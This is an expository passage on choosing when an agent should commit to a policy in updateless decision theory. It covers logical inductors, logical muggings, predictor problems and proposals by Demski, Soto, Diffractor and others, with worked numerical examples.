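Let L(n) be the deadline in problem n. If L(n) grows without limit, a designer can choose an f that also grows without limit but stays below it, such as the logarithm of L(n). If L(n) is constant, as in Troll Bridge, any f that grows without limit will eventually pass it. No single f suits every problem, because for any f there could be a predictor that stops at stage log₂ f(n).

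The stage at which beliefs become sensible is harder to identify. In *Predictable Exploration*, Demski wants the agent to decide as early as it sensibly can, but does not define "sensibly". That stage depends partly on how fine a distinction the agent has to draw. In Agent Simulates Predictor, even a market with perfect beliefs can't distinguish $1,001,000 from $1,000,000 before stage 1,001, though it can distinguish $1,000,000 from $1,000 at stage 2.

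### A window between two limits

As an invented example, suppose that for problem n = 2^20 (1,048,576), the market's beliefs become sensible at stage 50, the market settles a logical coin at stage 300, and a predictor stops at stage 1,024. An agent that wants to do well both in the mugging and against the predictor has to select its policy between stage 50 and stage 299.

| f, rounded down | Selection stage | Result |
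|---|---|---|
| Base-2 logarithm | 20 | Too early: beliefs are not yet sensible |
| Cube root | 101 | Suitable |
| Square root | 1,024 | Too late for both the coin and the predictor |

The selection has to come before stage 1,024, because the predictor needs time to work out which policy the agent selected. If the predictor needs until stage 5m to work out a selection made at stage m, the agent has to select by stage 204, and the cube root is still suitable. If the predictor needs until stage m², the agent has to select by stage 32. The agent's beliefs are not yet sensible at that stage, so no choice of f would work against this predictor.

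No f works for a coin that the market settles at stage 40 either, because the agent would have to select its policy before stage 40 to ignore the coin and after stage 50 to have sensible beliefs. Demski points out that a designer can always include an easier coin by making f slower, but that the agent then has to accept "crazier possibilities". At stage 39, the market may be unsure about the digit, about whether Omega rewards agents that pay, or even about how "and" works.

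A commenter on Demski's post asked whether the agent could look for muggings and predictors at the start and decide what to do as soon as it found one. Demski replied that the first market stages are too poor to recognise such problems or choose a sensible response. In the example, an agent that recognised the mugging at stage 50 would already know the result of a coin that the market settled at stage 40.

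### The price of a slower f

A slower f keeps the agent ignorant of the coin for longer, but it also delays sensible beliefs. The next table gives the first problem in which each f reaches stage 50, and the first in which it reaches stage 300.

| f | Reaches stage 50 at problem | Reaches stage 300 at problem |
|---|---|---|
| Square root | 2,500 | 90,000 |
| Cube root | 125,000 | 27,000,000 |
| Base-2 logarithm | 2^50, about 1.1 quadrillion | 2^300, about 2 × 10^90 |

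If the agent faced one problem a second, it would reach stage 50 in 42 minutes with the square root, about 35 hours with the cube root, and about 36 million years with the logarithm.

If Omega always asks about the same digit, an agent that uses the cube root pays from problem 125,000 to problem 26,999,999 and then stops. An agent that uses the logarithm keeps paying much longer, but it selects its policies for the first quadrillion problems using beliefs that are not yet sensible.

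Feedback from the agent's own results is slower still, but the delay is far shorter with a root than with the logarithm. The selection stage must reach 2^20 before it can start to reflect the payoff from problem 2^20. This happens at about problem 2^40 with the square root and problem 2^60 with the cube root. A moderately slow f can therefore learn from experience, though only after a very large number of problems.

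Garrabrant's 2016 plan was to treat the selection stage as a parameter and prove results for high values of it. Such a theorem would fix a stage m high enough for the inductor's beliefs to be sensible, then show that the agent does well in every problem beyond some number N(m). Beyond N(m), the digits are too distant for the inductor to have settled them by stage m, and the predictors run long enough to work out what the agent selected at that stage.

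If someone proved such a theorem for every m above some threshold, the designer could also use it to define a suitable f. For each n, f(n) could be the largest m, up to n, such that n exceeds N(m) and the N of every smaller setting. This f might grow extremely slowly, and a program could use it only if it could calculate N(m) or a bound on it. The theorem might not apply to a single problem with a known n, because n could be below N(m) for every acceptable m. Garrabrant said that the plan does not solve the problem of choosing a stage, but might allow researchers to analyse what a solution would achieve.

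### How many heuristics to allow

The example assumes the market learns the coin's outcome all at once. In practice, a market may pick up partial evidence over many stages, and it is then unclear how much of it the agent should use. In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski imagines a mugging that depends on whether a large pseudorandom number is prime, and asks how many heuristics for testing primality the agent should use when deciding whether to accept the gamble.

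Suppose the number is close to 10^50 and is in fact composite, but has no factor below 1,000. If the number is composite, Omega asks for $100, and if it is prime, Omega gives $1,000 to an agent that would have paid. As before, paying is the better policy when the probability that the number is prime is above 1/11, or about 9.1%.

| What the agent takes into account | Probability that the number is prime | Value of "pay when asked" |
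|---|---|---|
| Only the size of the number | 0.9% | −$90 |
| It is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 | 3.3% | −$64 |
| It has no factor below 100 | 7.2% | −$21 |
| It has no factor below 1,000 | 10.7% | $18 |
| It fails a standard test for primes | 0% | −$100 |

The agent refuses if it knows very little, pays if it has tried all the factors below 1,000, and refuses again once it has run a proper test. More thought can therefore move it from refusing to paying as well as from paying to refusing. Each row describes a reasonable state of partial knowledge, and nothing in mathematics determines which of these states the agent should use to make its choice.

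Demski accepts this in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. Someone outside a decision problem can ask what would happen if a different agent were placed in it. An agent inside the problem can approximate that view by going back to an early stage and asking what follows from each policy. But each stage gives a slightly different version of the problem, and none is marked as correct, although some have most of the properties people want.

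One commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* proposed that the agent consider how Omega picked the fact, instead of returning to an artificial state of ignorance about the fact itself. The commenter's example was an Omega that would have paid if the second prime number were 4. Demski at first objected that this could lead the agent to accept bad gambles just because Omega thought them fair. An agent shouldn't give up $10 for $1,000,000 in a world that its own early beliefs treat as wildly improbable.

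Both partly changed their minds and came to think the answer depends on whether Omega picks its facts fairly. With this approach, the question becomes how much to forget about Omega instead of how much mathematics to forget. The commenter had no answer for how far back the agent should go.

Another candidate rule is for the agent to select its policy using everything it can calculate but nothing it observes. A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) favours this rule because it never discourages an agent from thinking clearly, and accepts that the agent would lose some value in muggings with a logical coin. In early policy selection, the agent would follow the rule by setting f(n) equal to n and keeping observations out of the market. It would then also take both boxes in Agent Simulates Predictor, since it could calculate the prediction before selecting a policy.

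Martín Soto, who worked on the problem with Demski in 2023, replied that philosophers have long doubted whether there is a sharp line between facts known by reasoning and facts known by observation. Soto was unsure whether this doubt matters in practice. Another commenter thought the line was clear enough, because an agent with unlimited computing power would still learn from observation but would have nothing left to calculate. That seems right as a definition, but it does not show that an agent should treat the two kinds of fact differently. A slow predictor can exploit knowledge that the agent gained purely by calculating.

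### Learning what the predictor will not change

In the cases so far, an agent that knew more when it selected its policy had better beliefs in general but lost a particular commitment. In one example from *Doubts about Updatelessness*, an agent gains by learning something about Omega's coin itself. The first of two bits, which Diffractor calls the auxiliary bit, is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The second bit is Omega's coin, and it matches the first 75% of the time. If the second bit is 0, Omega asks for $1, and if it is 1, Omega gives $2 to an agent that would have paid. The agent may look at the auxiliary bit before it chooses a policy.

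An agent that doesn't look should always pay, which earns

0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

dollars on average. An agent that looks can pay only when the auxiliary bit is 1. In that case, paying is worth 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = 1.25. When the auxiliary bit is 0, paying would be worth 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.25, so the agent refuses and gets nothing. Its average is therefore half of 1.25, or 0.625. Looking first is worth an extra 12.5 cents.

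This works only if the auxiliary bit keeps its real value when Omega imagines the second bit as 0. Suppose Omega instead imagines a world in which both bits are 0. The agent that looks first refuses in that world, so it never receives the $2. It still pays $1 whenever the auxiliary bit is really 1 and the second bit is 0, which happens one time in eight, so it loses 12.5 cents on average. An agent that always pays still earns 50 cents on average.

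Diffractor extends the example to any information that stays the same in the worlds Omega imagines. After learning it, the agent can select the best policy given that information or the policy it would have selected without looking, so looking can't make it worse off on average. This is the standard proof that free information never has negative value, with policies in place of actions. Diffractor notes that the proof uses ordinary probabilities and so doesn't quite cover logical inductors.

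The result suggests that the agent should learn everything the predictor will hold fixed, and then choose its policy. To follow this rule, the agent has to know what the predictor will hold fixed. For a logical coin, this depends on how Omega alters the agent's calculations, which is unclear. There may also be no value of f that satisfies the rule. For example, if the market settles the second bit at stage 300 and the auxiliary bit at stage 400, there is no selection stage at which the market has learned the auxiliary bit but not the coin.

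### One dial and many facts

In February 2024, Soto described the options more generally. Suppose an agent might learn three facts, p, q and r. It can commit to ignoring any combination of them, from none to all three, which gives eight commitments. Ignoring p and q is more updateless than ignoring p alone. But ignoring only p is neither more nor less updateless than ignoring only q, because each commitment ignores a fact that the other doesn't. The eight commitments form a lattice, in which some pairs are ordered and others are not.

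The function f can reach only a few points of the lattice. Suppose the market settles p at stage 40, q at stage 300 and r at stage 400. Depending on when it selects its policy, the agent can be ignorant of all three facts, of q and r, of r alone, or of nothing. These are four of the eight possible commitments. With ten facts that the market settles one after another, varying the selection stage can produce only 11 of the 1,024 possible commitments. In Diffractor's example, the agent wants to use r and ignore q, but none of the four commitments allows this.

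But f determines only which facts the agent uses to rank its policies. The policy it selects can respond to anything in P_n. The agent could therefore use the market at stage 50 to select "pay only if the auxiliary bit is 1", even though the market will not settle that bit until stage 400. The agent would then earn the full 0.625. Demski made a similar point in reply to the commenter who wanted to detect muggings at the start. For some information, the agent should ask how it wants its action to respond, rather than ignoring the information or updating on it.

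An early market can thus reach any point of the lattice if the set of policies includes a suitable program for that point and the market's beliefs are good enough to pick it. Soto gives the example of an agent that expects to need a digit of pi only to answer a question on a television quiz. It can commit to calculating the digit for the quiz and ignoring it if Omega appears. An agent that foresees every use of a fact loses nothing by committing early. Usually, though, the agent doesn't know which situations it will face or which facts will matter in them.

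Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that learning everything first and deciding afterwards what to use only moves the difficulty to the later decision, which would depend on everything the agent had learned. For example, an agent that knows the digit is even will calculate that ignoring this costs it $100 and brings it nothing, so it won't ignore the digit unless it has already committed to doing so.

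The choice is harder still when the number of possible facts is infinite. There are then more sets of facts than computer programs, so most points of the lattice correspond to commitments that no program could carry out. An agent can commit only to a program that accepts some facts and rejects others, and it must commit without knowing everything the program will accept. Learning more about the program's behaviour before committing also means learning facts.

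A simple program might reject every sentence that mentions the digit. The agent could easily predict its behaviour, but the program would let through a sentence about another quantity that implies the digit. A more capable program might run a copy of the agent's whole reasoning on each fact to judge whether it is safe. The copy would catch more sentences that reveal the digit indirectly, but it would have to learn each fact to judge it, and Soto thinks some facts could already do harm at that point. Soto also doubts that a more elaborate formal account would help much in deciding which facts to ignore.

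### Selecting in several stages

If one early stage can't be trusted to make the whole choice, the designer might divide the choice among several stages. A commenter on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* asked why the agent should not start at stage f(f(n)). The prices at that stage would determine how to use the prices at stage f(n), which would determine how to choose an action using P_n.

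If f(n) is the square root of n, then in problem 2^20 of the earlier example f(n) is 1,024 and f(f(n)) is 32. Selecting at stage 1,024 was too late, because the market had settled the coin at stage 300. But suppose the instruction chosen at stage 32 for use at stage 1,024 is "select the policy with the highest expected payoff, except that the agent must pay if Omega asks". The agent would then pay Omega and have well-informed policies for everything else. It would pay even for the coin that the market settled at stage 40, for which no single selection stage was suitable.

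However, stage 32 comes before stage 50, when beliefs become sensible, so its instruction might be useless or exempt the wrong cases. If the instruction is only for stage 1,024 to select whatever policy looks best, the agent refuses to pay, as it would with a single late selection stage. The extra stage helps if the market's beliefs about muggings become sensible before its beliefs about most other things. That is possible, but no theorem about logical inductors guarantees it.

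Soto replied that several levels of delegation seem better than one, because we can imagine cases where they help. They give the agent more protection against using facts it should have ignored, but they also give more influence to a very early stage that may choose badly. How fast f should grow is still an open question, and the designer now also has to decide how many levels to use.

Soto had tried the idea in *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*, a technical report written with Demski and Alex Appel for the 2023 symposium of PIBBSS, a research fellowship (*Martín Soto CV*). The report uses logical inductors to model an agent that keeps learning about mathematics as it decides. One reader described many participants jointly improving a data structure that the agent uses to make its decisions. The report's Appendix E adds further levels of delegation. Soto later wrote that the three had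 hoped to reconcile learning with the advantages of commitment, but that the framework only made the conflict clearer. It left exactly what the agent should update on as a free parameter.

Demski ended the 2017 post by asking whether there was anything formal to say about the best point to commit. Demski thought it would be surprising if there were a principled way to avoid both the chaos of a very early market and the knowledge that the agent should ignore, but also surprising if there were nothing formal to say. Soto answered that no general solution exists, because the chaos is a lack of information and the knowledge to be ignored is an excess of it. To stop at the right point, an agent would already have to know which information it wanted. It could know this only if it had thought for so long that it had already learned too much, or if it had started with the right beliefs by luck.

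This argument is a convincing reason not to expect one rule to work from any starting beliefs, but some rules could still work under narrower conditions. Soto mentions unpublished results by Diffractor in which updateless policies are fairly easy to compute and do well in the long run, as long as not too many facts are harmful to learn. An agent might also find that certain kinds of facts are nearly always safe to learn, and learn those freely before it commits.

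In the discussion of the 2017 post, Demski had suggested relying on human intuitions about which facts an AI should be updateless about. An AI that ignores too much could hand control to beings that people don't think exist, because its early beliefs still give those beings some weight. One that ignores too little could miss the chance to cooperate with distant agents that reason in the same way. Soto agreed that researchers would have to consider human beliefs and the problems that actually arise, and said that some choices of f may work well for those problems.

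A designer could put some of that knowledge into the traders' starting weights. If better weights made the market's beliefs sensible at stage 30 instead of stage 50, while the market still settled the easy coin at stage 40, an agent could select its policy between stages 30 and 40 and pay. The weights would have to improve the market's general beliefs without favouring traders that compute the coin's outcome sooner.

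## When early beliefs are wrong: locked-in policies and ways to revise them

The agent relies on prices from a fairly early stage, whatever f the designer chooses. Because a logical inductor's guarantees hold only in the limit, those prices can be arbitrarily bad. They depend largely on which traders start with money, and the definition of a logical inductor doesn't specify those traders.

A simplified betting pool shows how a rich trader can make a harmful policy look best. An agent can press a button or leave it alone. Leaving it alone earns 0.6. The button either pays 1 on every press or pays nothing on every press, and in fact it pays nothing. The rich trader has $90 and thinks there is a 90% chance that the button pays. The poor trader has $10 and puts the chance at 10%. Each divides all its money between the two outcomes according to these probabilities:

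| | Bet on "pays" | Bet on "doesn't pay" |
|---|---|---|
| Rich trader | $81 | $9 |
| Poor trader | $1 | $9 |
| Total | $82 | $18 |

The price of "the button pays" is therefore 82 cents. Pressing looks better than leaving the button alone, so the agent selects "press the button" and earns nothing.

A single result is enough to change the agent's choice. Once the market receives the result that a press paid nothing, the traders who bet on "doesn't pay" share the $100 in proportion to their bets. Each trader now has $50, the price falls to 50 cents, and the agent doesn't press the button. But the result has to reach the selection stage first. If the button first appears in problem 2^20 and only the agent's own results reveal what it does, that takes about a trillion problems, even when f is the square root.

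### Mistakes within one long problem

That mistake is at least temporary, because the problems are separate and f(n) grows from one to the next. In 2017 Demski also considered a single problem that requires many actions. The agent selects one policy at stage f(n) and follows it throughout. At each step, the policy receives new observations, which can include prices from a later market stage. Because n is fixed during the problem, f(n) is too, so a mistaken selection lasts until the end unless the policy itself includes a way to correct it.

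Suppose the agent faces the same button 1,000 times in one problem. It could always press, never press, or test the button by pressing once and continuing only if it pays. If p is the early price of "the button pays", always pressing has expected value 1,000p and testing has expected value 1,000p + 599.4(1 − p).

| Policy | Early estimate if p is 82% | Early estimate if p is 100% | Actual earnings |
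|---|---|---|---|
| Always press | 820 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Never press | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Test, then decide | 927.9 | 1,000 | 599.4 |

At 82%, the early market is badly wrong about the button but still assigns some probability to the truth. The agent therefore selects the test and loses only 0.6. At 100%, testing looks no better than always pressing, so the agent may press the button 1,000 times without gaining anything.

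The market's beliefs also have to make the result of one press informative about the next. If the market assigns each press an independent 82% chance of success, a failure is no reason to stop. By the market's estimate, the test is then worth only about 780, less than the 820 for always pressing.

### When the best policy is to wait

The agent can also select an early policy of thinking for longer before choosing, instead of testing a particular belief. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* notes that this works only if the agent already believes, at that early stage, that its beliefs are poor.

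*UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024), a series on adapting updateless decision theory to agents with limited computing power, examines when an agent should wait. Suppose an agent currently values action A at 5 and action B at 6. It expects further thought to change these values to either 9 and 4 or 1 and 8, with equal probability. If it chooses now, it takes B and expects 6. If it waits, it will take A in the first case and B in the second, for an average of 8.5. When the current values are averages of the possible later values, as they are here, the expected value of the best later choice can't be lower than that of the best current one.

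According to *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, logical inductors come to favour waiting for this reason, provided that committing to an action now is worth no more than the value the agent expects to assign to that action later. This assumption fails if another party can see an early commitment but can't predict what the agent will decide after more thought, like the predictor in Agent Simulates Predictor. If that party adds 10 to the payoff when the agent commits to B now, committing is worth 16, while waiting is still worth 8.5. The assumption also fails if the agent has reason to expect its later estimates to be systematically wrong.

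An early market therefore has to predict accurately when waiting would forfeit a useful commitment, as well as how poor its own beliefs are. A rich trader that wrongly bets that every problem involves a slow predictor could make the agent commit at once in problems where it should wait.

### Would the agent replace its own method?

An agent is reflectively consistent if, given the chance to rewrite its program, it would keep its way of making decisions. Demski thought in 2017 that some form of reflective consistency was probably provable for a single long problem. If the selected policy would prefer to hand over to another policy that runs about as fast, it can instead look up what the later market expects that policy to do, and do the same. The argument requires a limit on how long policies may run, and it excludes rewrites that only make the code faster and cases in which Omega pays the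 agent to rewrite itself.

Demski was not satisfied with this kind of consistency, since it may exist only because the policy is locked in. An agent following "always press" never considers a replacement, but that is no reason to trust the policy. A better policy might have the agent identify other policies that would do well and copy them, but nothing ensures that the early stage selects such a policy. Demski wanted an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use and still approve of its own method, and did not expect early policy selection to provide this.

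Garrabrant explains the difficulty as a problem of delegation. If an agent knows all of mathematics from the start, its later selves are no more intelligent than its first self, so the first self can choose a simple map from observations to actions for them to follow without thinking. An agent that is still learning mathematics can't anticipate every calculation its later selves will make, so it has to hand control to a more powerful program that it doesn't understand. Garrabrant groups this with other cases in which a limited agent directs a stronger one, usually a person directing an AI. To be stable, the agent needs a centre of control simple enough for its early self to follow, and its later self must still serve that centre with all its added ability.

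Early policy selection can fail by ignoring the later market or by giving it too much control. The early market can easily evaluate "always press", but that policy makes no use of the later market. "Take whichever action P_n rates higher" uses the later market fully but leaves every decision to it, so the agent refuses to pay Omega.

Defenders of complete updatelessness argue that any agent that updates will want to bind its later self in advance, so only an agent that never updates is stable. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* replies that nobody had shown that an updateless agent would keep its own method either. An agent that starts with a broad prior may rewrite itself because it knows so little. In March 2025, Demski and colleagues sketched basic results on when agents keep their properties over time, covering several versions of updateless decision theory. Even a complete result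 of this kind would not show that the beliefs the agent keeps using are good.

### Letting the early beliefs learn slowly

Soto favours slow-learning policy selection, in which a small agent with little computing time recommends policies to a large agent. Both keep learning, but the small one learns much more slowly. If the small agent thinks paying Omega is right, the large agent pays until the small agent changes its mind, which takes a long time. Early policy selection already works like this across a sequence of problems. Slow learning extends it to a single long problem by letting the selection stage advance as the problem goes on.

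In the problem with 1,000 presses, suppose the small agent learns each result 100 steps late. The large agent presses the button 100 times, then leaves it alone for the other 900 steps and earns 540. With no delay, it would earn 599.4. A longer delay increases the loss from mistakes, but it also protects useful commitments for longer by keeping the agent ignorant of facts it wants to ignore, such as Omega's digit.

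Soto thinks that any problem this method can't solve is unsolvable in principle, because an agent can't both update on a fact and not update on it. A commenter replied that the choice is less stark, because an agent can know a fact without using it to choose a policy, as early policy selection does with P_n. But the early stage still has to choose a good policy.

Demski's 2024 post describes a similar rule, Eventual Learning. At each time t, the agent acts like an updateless agent whose prior is what it would have believed at some earlier time, and this earlier time advances without limit. Demski argues for the rule mainly with an imaginary place called Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward agents for having an updateful policy on Earth.

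Suppose the agent's initial beliefs give Lizard World a 1% probability, and the lizards pay $100,000 to any agent that would refuse Omega on Earth. If Omega's reward is $1,000, paying Omega has an expected value of $450 on Earth, or $445.50 after allowing for the 1% chance of Lizard World. Refusing has an expected value of $1,000. An agent that never updates therefore refuses Omega, even after years on Earth without meeting a lizard. Under Eventual Learning, the probability of Lizard World eventually falls below about 0.45%, and the agent starts to pay Omega.

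The same rule also makes the agent stop paying if Omega keeps using the same digit, since the agent eventually updates on that digit too. Demski would like the agent to keep paying when each mugging uses a new coin, but whether it does depends on how fast it learns, which the rule doesn't specify. Even a completely updateful agent, which always uses its latest beliefs, satisfies Demski's broader condition for learning.

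Demski's imagined opponent objects that an updateless agent gives up something on Earth only when it has a good reason, such as the lizards' reward, and that Eventual Learning requires it to ignore that reason. Demski answers that a reason may be good according to the prior without actually being good. Suppose the designers of an AI know exactly what people value but have two candidates for the human prior, and acting on the wrong one could be catastrophic. They would want the AI to learn which candidate is right, even if they wanted it to be updateless about most other things. Demski argues that people are in the same position, since they are still working out which prior they endorse. This is a strong argument for allowing some revision, but it doesn't provide a way for the agent to tell a correction to its prior from an ordinary observation that it should ignore.

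Garrabrant and Diffractor both suggested to Demski that the agent's hypotheses could bargain with each other over the policy. Suppose the agent refuses Omega in a share r of cases, and the lizards pay in proportion to r. An agent that maximises its expected payoff always refuses, because the lizards offer so much. If the two hypotheses instead use a version of the Nash bargaining solution weighted by their probabilities, the agent maximises

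[450(1 − r)]^0.99 × [100,000r]^0.01.

This is highest when r is 1%, whatever reward the lizards offer, so they can't gain influence by raising it. That fits Demski's hope that bargaining would limit the influence of "greedy" hypotheses. Bargaining doesn't by itself explain why the agent should pay Omega, because the hypothesis under which it pays gets nothing in return. Demski had to assume that the payment was part of some larger bargain, and called the idea hand-wavy.

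### Possibilities the agent had not considered

An agent can also go wrong because a possibility never occurred to it. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose that an agent that becomes aware of a new possibility should revise its prior to include it and then reconsider its commitments. They worry that commitment races might lead advanced AI systems to commit before thinking of something that would have changed their choice.

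Their proposal differs from updating on an observation. The agent asks what its prior should have been if it had known about the possibility from the start. In an example discussed in the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness*, Alice becomes aware that the predictor may be "Crazy". Suppose for illustration that a Crazy predictor asks for $100 after tails but never pays after heads. If Alice's revised prior gives this a probability of c, her commitment to pay is worth

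450(1 − c) − 50c = 450 − 500c

dollars. She keeps the commitment unless c is above 90%. She continues to ignore the result of the coin toss, whereas an agent that updated on tails would refuse for every value of c.

Early market stages have a similar awareness problem, because each prices only finitely many sentences. If an important possibility involves a sentence that stage 20 did not price, the agent needs a way to determine what the stage-20 price should have been, and a logical inductor provides no rule for this. The agent could use a later stage's price, but that price may already reflect the digit that the agent wanted to ignore.

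In the comments on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of the original proposers notes that their version also allows an agent to revise its prior by reflecting on how to set priors. Demski's version goes further by letting ordinary evidence gradually change the prior. LessWrong's topic page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, uses the name for approaches that allow some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. It lists both posts and Demski's *Geometric UDT* (November 2025).

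Soto doesn't think this approach escapes the conflict between learning and commitment. On Soto's account, it involves looking for partial commitments that seem beneficial given what people now know about game theory, and that knowledge is itself a prior. A commenter replied that if the agent knows a specific reason why revising its commitments would do harm, such as punishment by others, the approach can lead it not to revise them. If the agent knows of no such reason, the commenter saw no basis for expecting harm.

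### Early beliefs that can answer later questions

An agent would not need to revise its first policy if its early beliefs already allowed for everything it might later work out, because that policy would then respond properly to each later calculation. Demski's 2019 post calls this the ideal and says that nobody had found such beliefs. One obstacle is that a broader prior leaves more room for hypotheses like Lizard World. Another is that a small set of beliefs may not be able to represent all the ways a larger set could turn out.

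*UDT1.01* takes a more modest approach, in which the early beliefs are a program that the agent can query later. An ordinary logical inductor doesn't allow this, because it computes all of a stage's prices together, and its traders can use the price of any sentence to decide how to bet on another. An agent at stage 1,000,000 can't find out what price stage 20 would have given to a sentence it never priced.

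Diffractor's solution arranges the sentences in an infinite hotel, with sentences of length n on floor n. A trader starts on the ground floor with its money and moves up. On floor n, it can use only prices from the current or earlier stages, and only for sentences no longer than n. It divides its money between bets, an amount left on that floor for the next stage, and an amount to take upstairs. When the deductive process proves a sentence, the bank pays that sentence's owners on the ground floor at the next stage.

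This makes each price a finite calculation. To find the stage 20 price of a sentence 300 characters long, the agent computes the first 300 floors for the first 20 stages, or 6,000 sets of prices. It can ignore longer sentences. No trader can spend more than it brought upstairs or had left there earlier.

Longer questions take more computation to answer, and that computation could settle facts the early beliefs are supposed to leave uncertain. Diffractor therefore suggests a thinking time proportional to the length of the question. The trillionth digit of pi would get about 12 units of time and the quadrillionth about 15, far too little to calculate either. The agent would still pay Omega when the request for money depends on one of those digits, but would refuse if it depended on 206,892,346 being even, because the agent can see that as soon as it has read the number.

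The hotel supplies prices that an early stage would otherwise lack, but it doesn't make them accurate. The rich trader from the button example could also use its money on the higher floors and distort the prices of long sentences. Diffractor also found that the construction couldn't have every desirable property at once, and could not get a logical inductor to work inside the full UDT1.01 algorithm.

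The algorithm limits the damage from poor early beliefs by using them only for certain effects. The agent uses its current beliefs to judge the ordinary future consequences of an action, so it would stop pressing the button once it had seen the button fail. It judges effects in a branch that didn't happen, such as the reward Omega would have paid for an odd digit, using the beliefs of its most recent self that did not yet know which branch it was in. It judges effects on its own past using the beliefs of the past self that expected to be affected. A fourth term corrects for cases where the earlier self expected the later one to overlook the special power of an early commitment.

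Commitments in this scheme bind the agent only up to a limit. In a mugging with even odds and a $1,000 reward, for example, the earlier self would have agreed to pay up to $1,000. If handing over $100 would unexpectedly cost the agent $5,000, perhaps because it needs the cash for an urgent repair, it can keep the money.

Diffractor also explains why an agent can't learn to be updateless in every possible environment. If an agent makes ten observations in turn, each with two possible results, and chooses between two actions before each one, it can face 1,023 different histories. That gives 2^1,023 policies, or about 9 × 10^307. *UDT1.01* points out that for each policy, there could be an environment that rewards exactly that policy and punishes all the others. No learning method does well in all of these environments. Diffractor concludes that researchers have to restrict the environments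 they consider, so that an agent can learn from experience which commitments lead to good outcomes.

Some would object that such an agent is just updating, but Diffractor answers that an updateless agent also relies on a huge amount of information about its environment, which the problem description includes in its prior without giving the source. The series began in March 2024 with ten parts planned and the algorithm due in the eighth, but Diffractor's series page lists only five parts.

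### Do updateless agents need to fear information?

In 2024 Yudkowsky objected to Soto's description of updateless agents as afraid to learn. Yudkowsky wrote that for an updateless agent, learning means reacting to new information as its past self would have wanted, so it has no need to remain ignorant unless another agent punishes it just for having learned something. Yudkowsky argued that the other agent should end up worse off for doing so.

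Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn and can let its actions depend on what it learns. The difficulty is deciding which actions should depend on which information, which the agent has to do using its prior. More dependence lets it respond better to some situations but lets others exploit it in some of them. Soto knew of no rule for making this choice that works whatever the agent believes.

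The 1,000 presses illustrate both positions. An agent that tests the button loses almost nothing and has no reason to avoid learning the result, as Yudkowsky would expect. But whether an agent chooses to test depends on its early beliefs. An agent that starts out certain that the button pays can see it fail 999 times and press it again, because its policy doesn't depend on the failures.

Soto added that updateless agents may do worse on average in complex environments, because their early beliefs can trap them in this way. Agents with different priors may also adopt policies that clash. Soto had seen no convincing argument that most superintelligent agents would arrive at beliefs that let them coordinate, and asked Yudkowsky for one.
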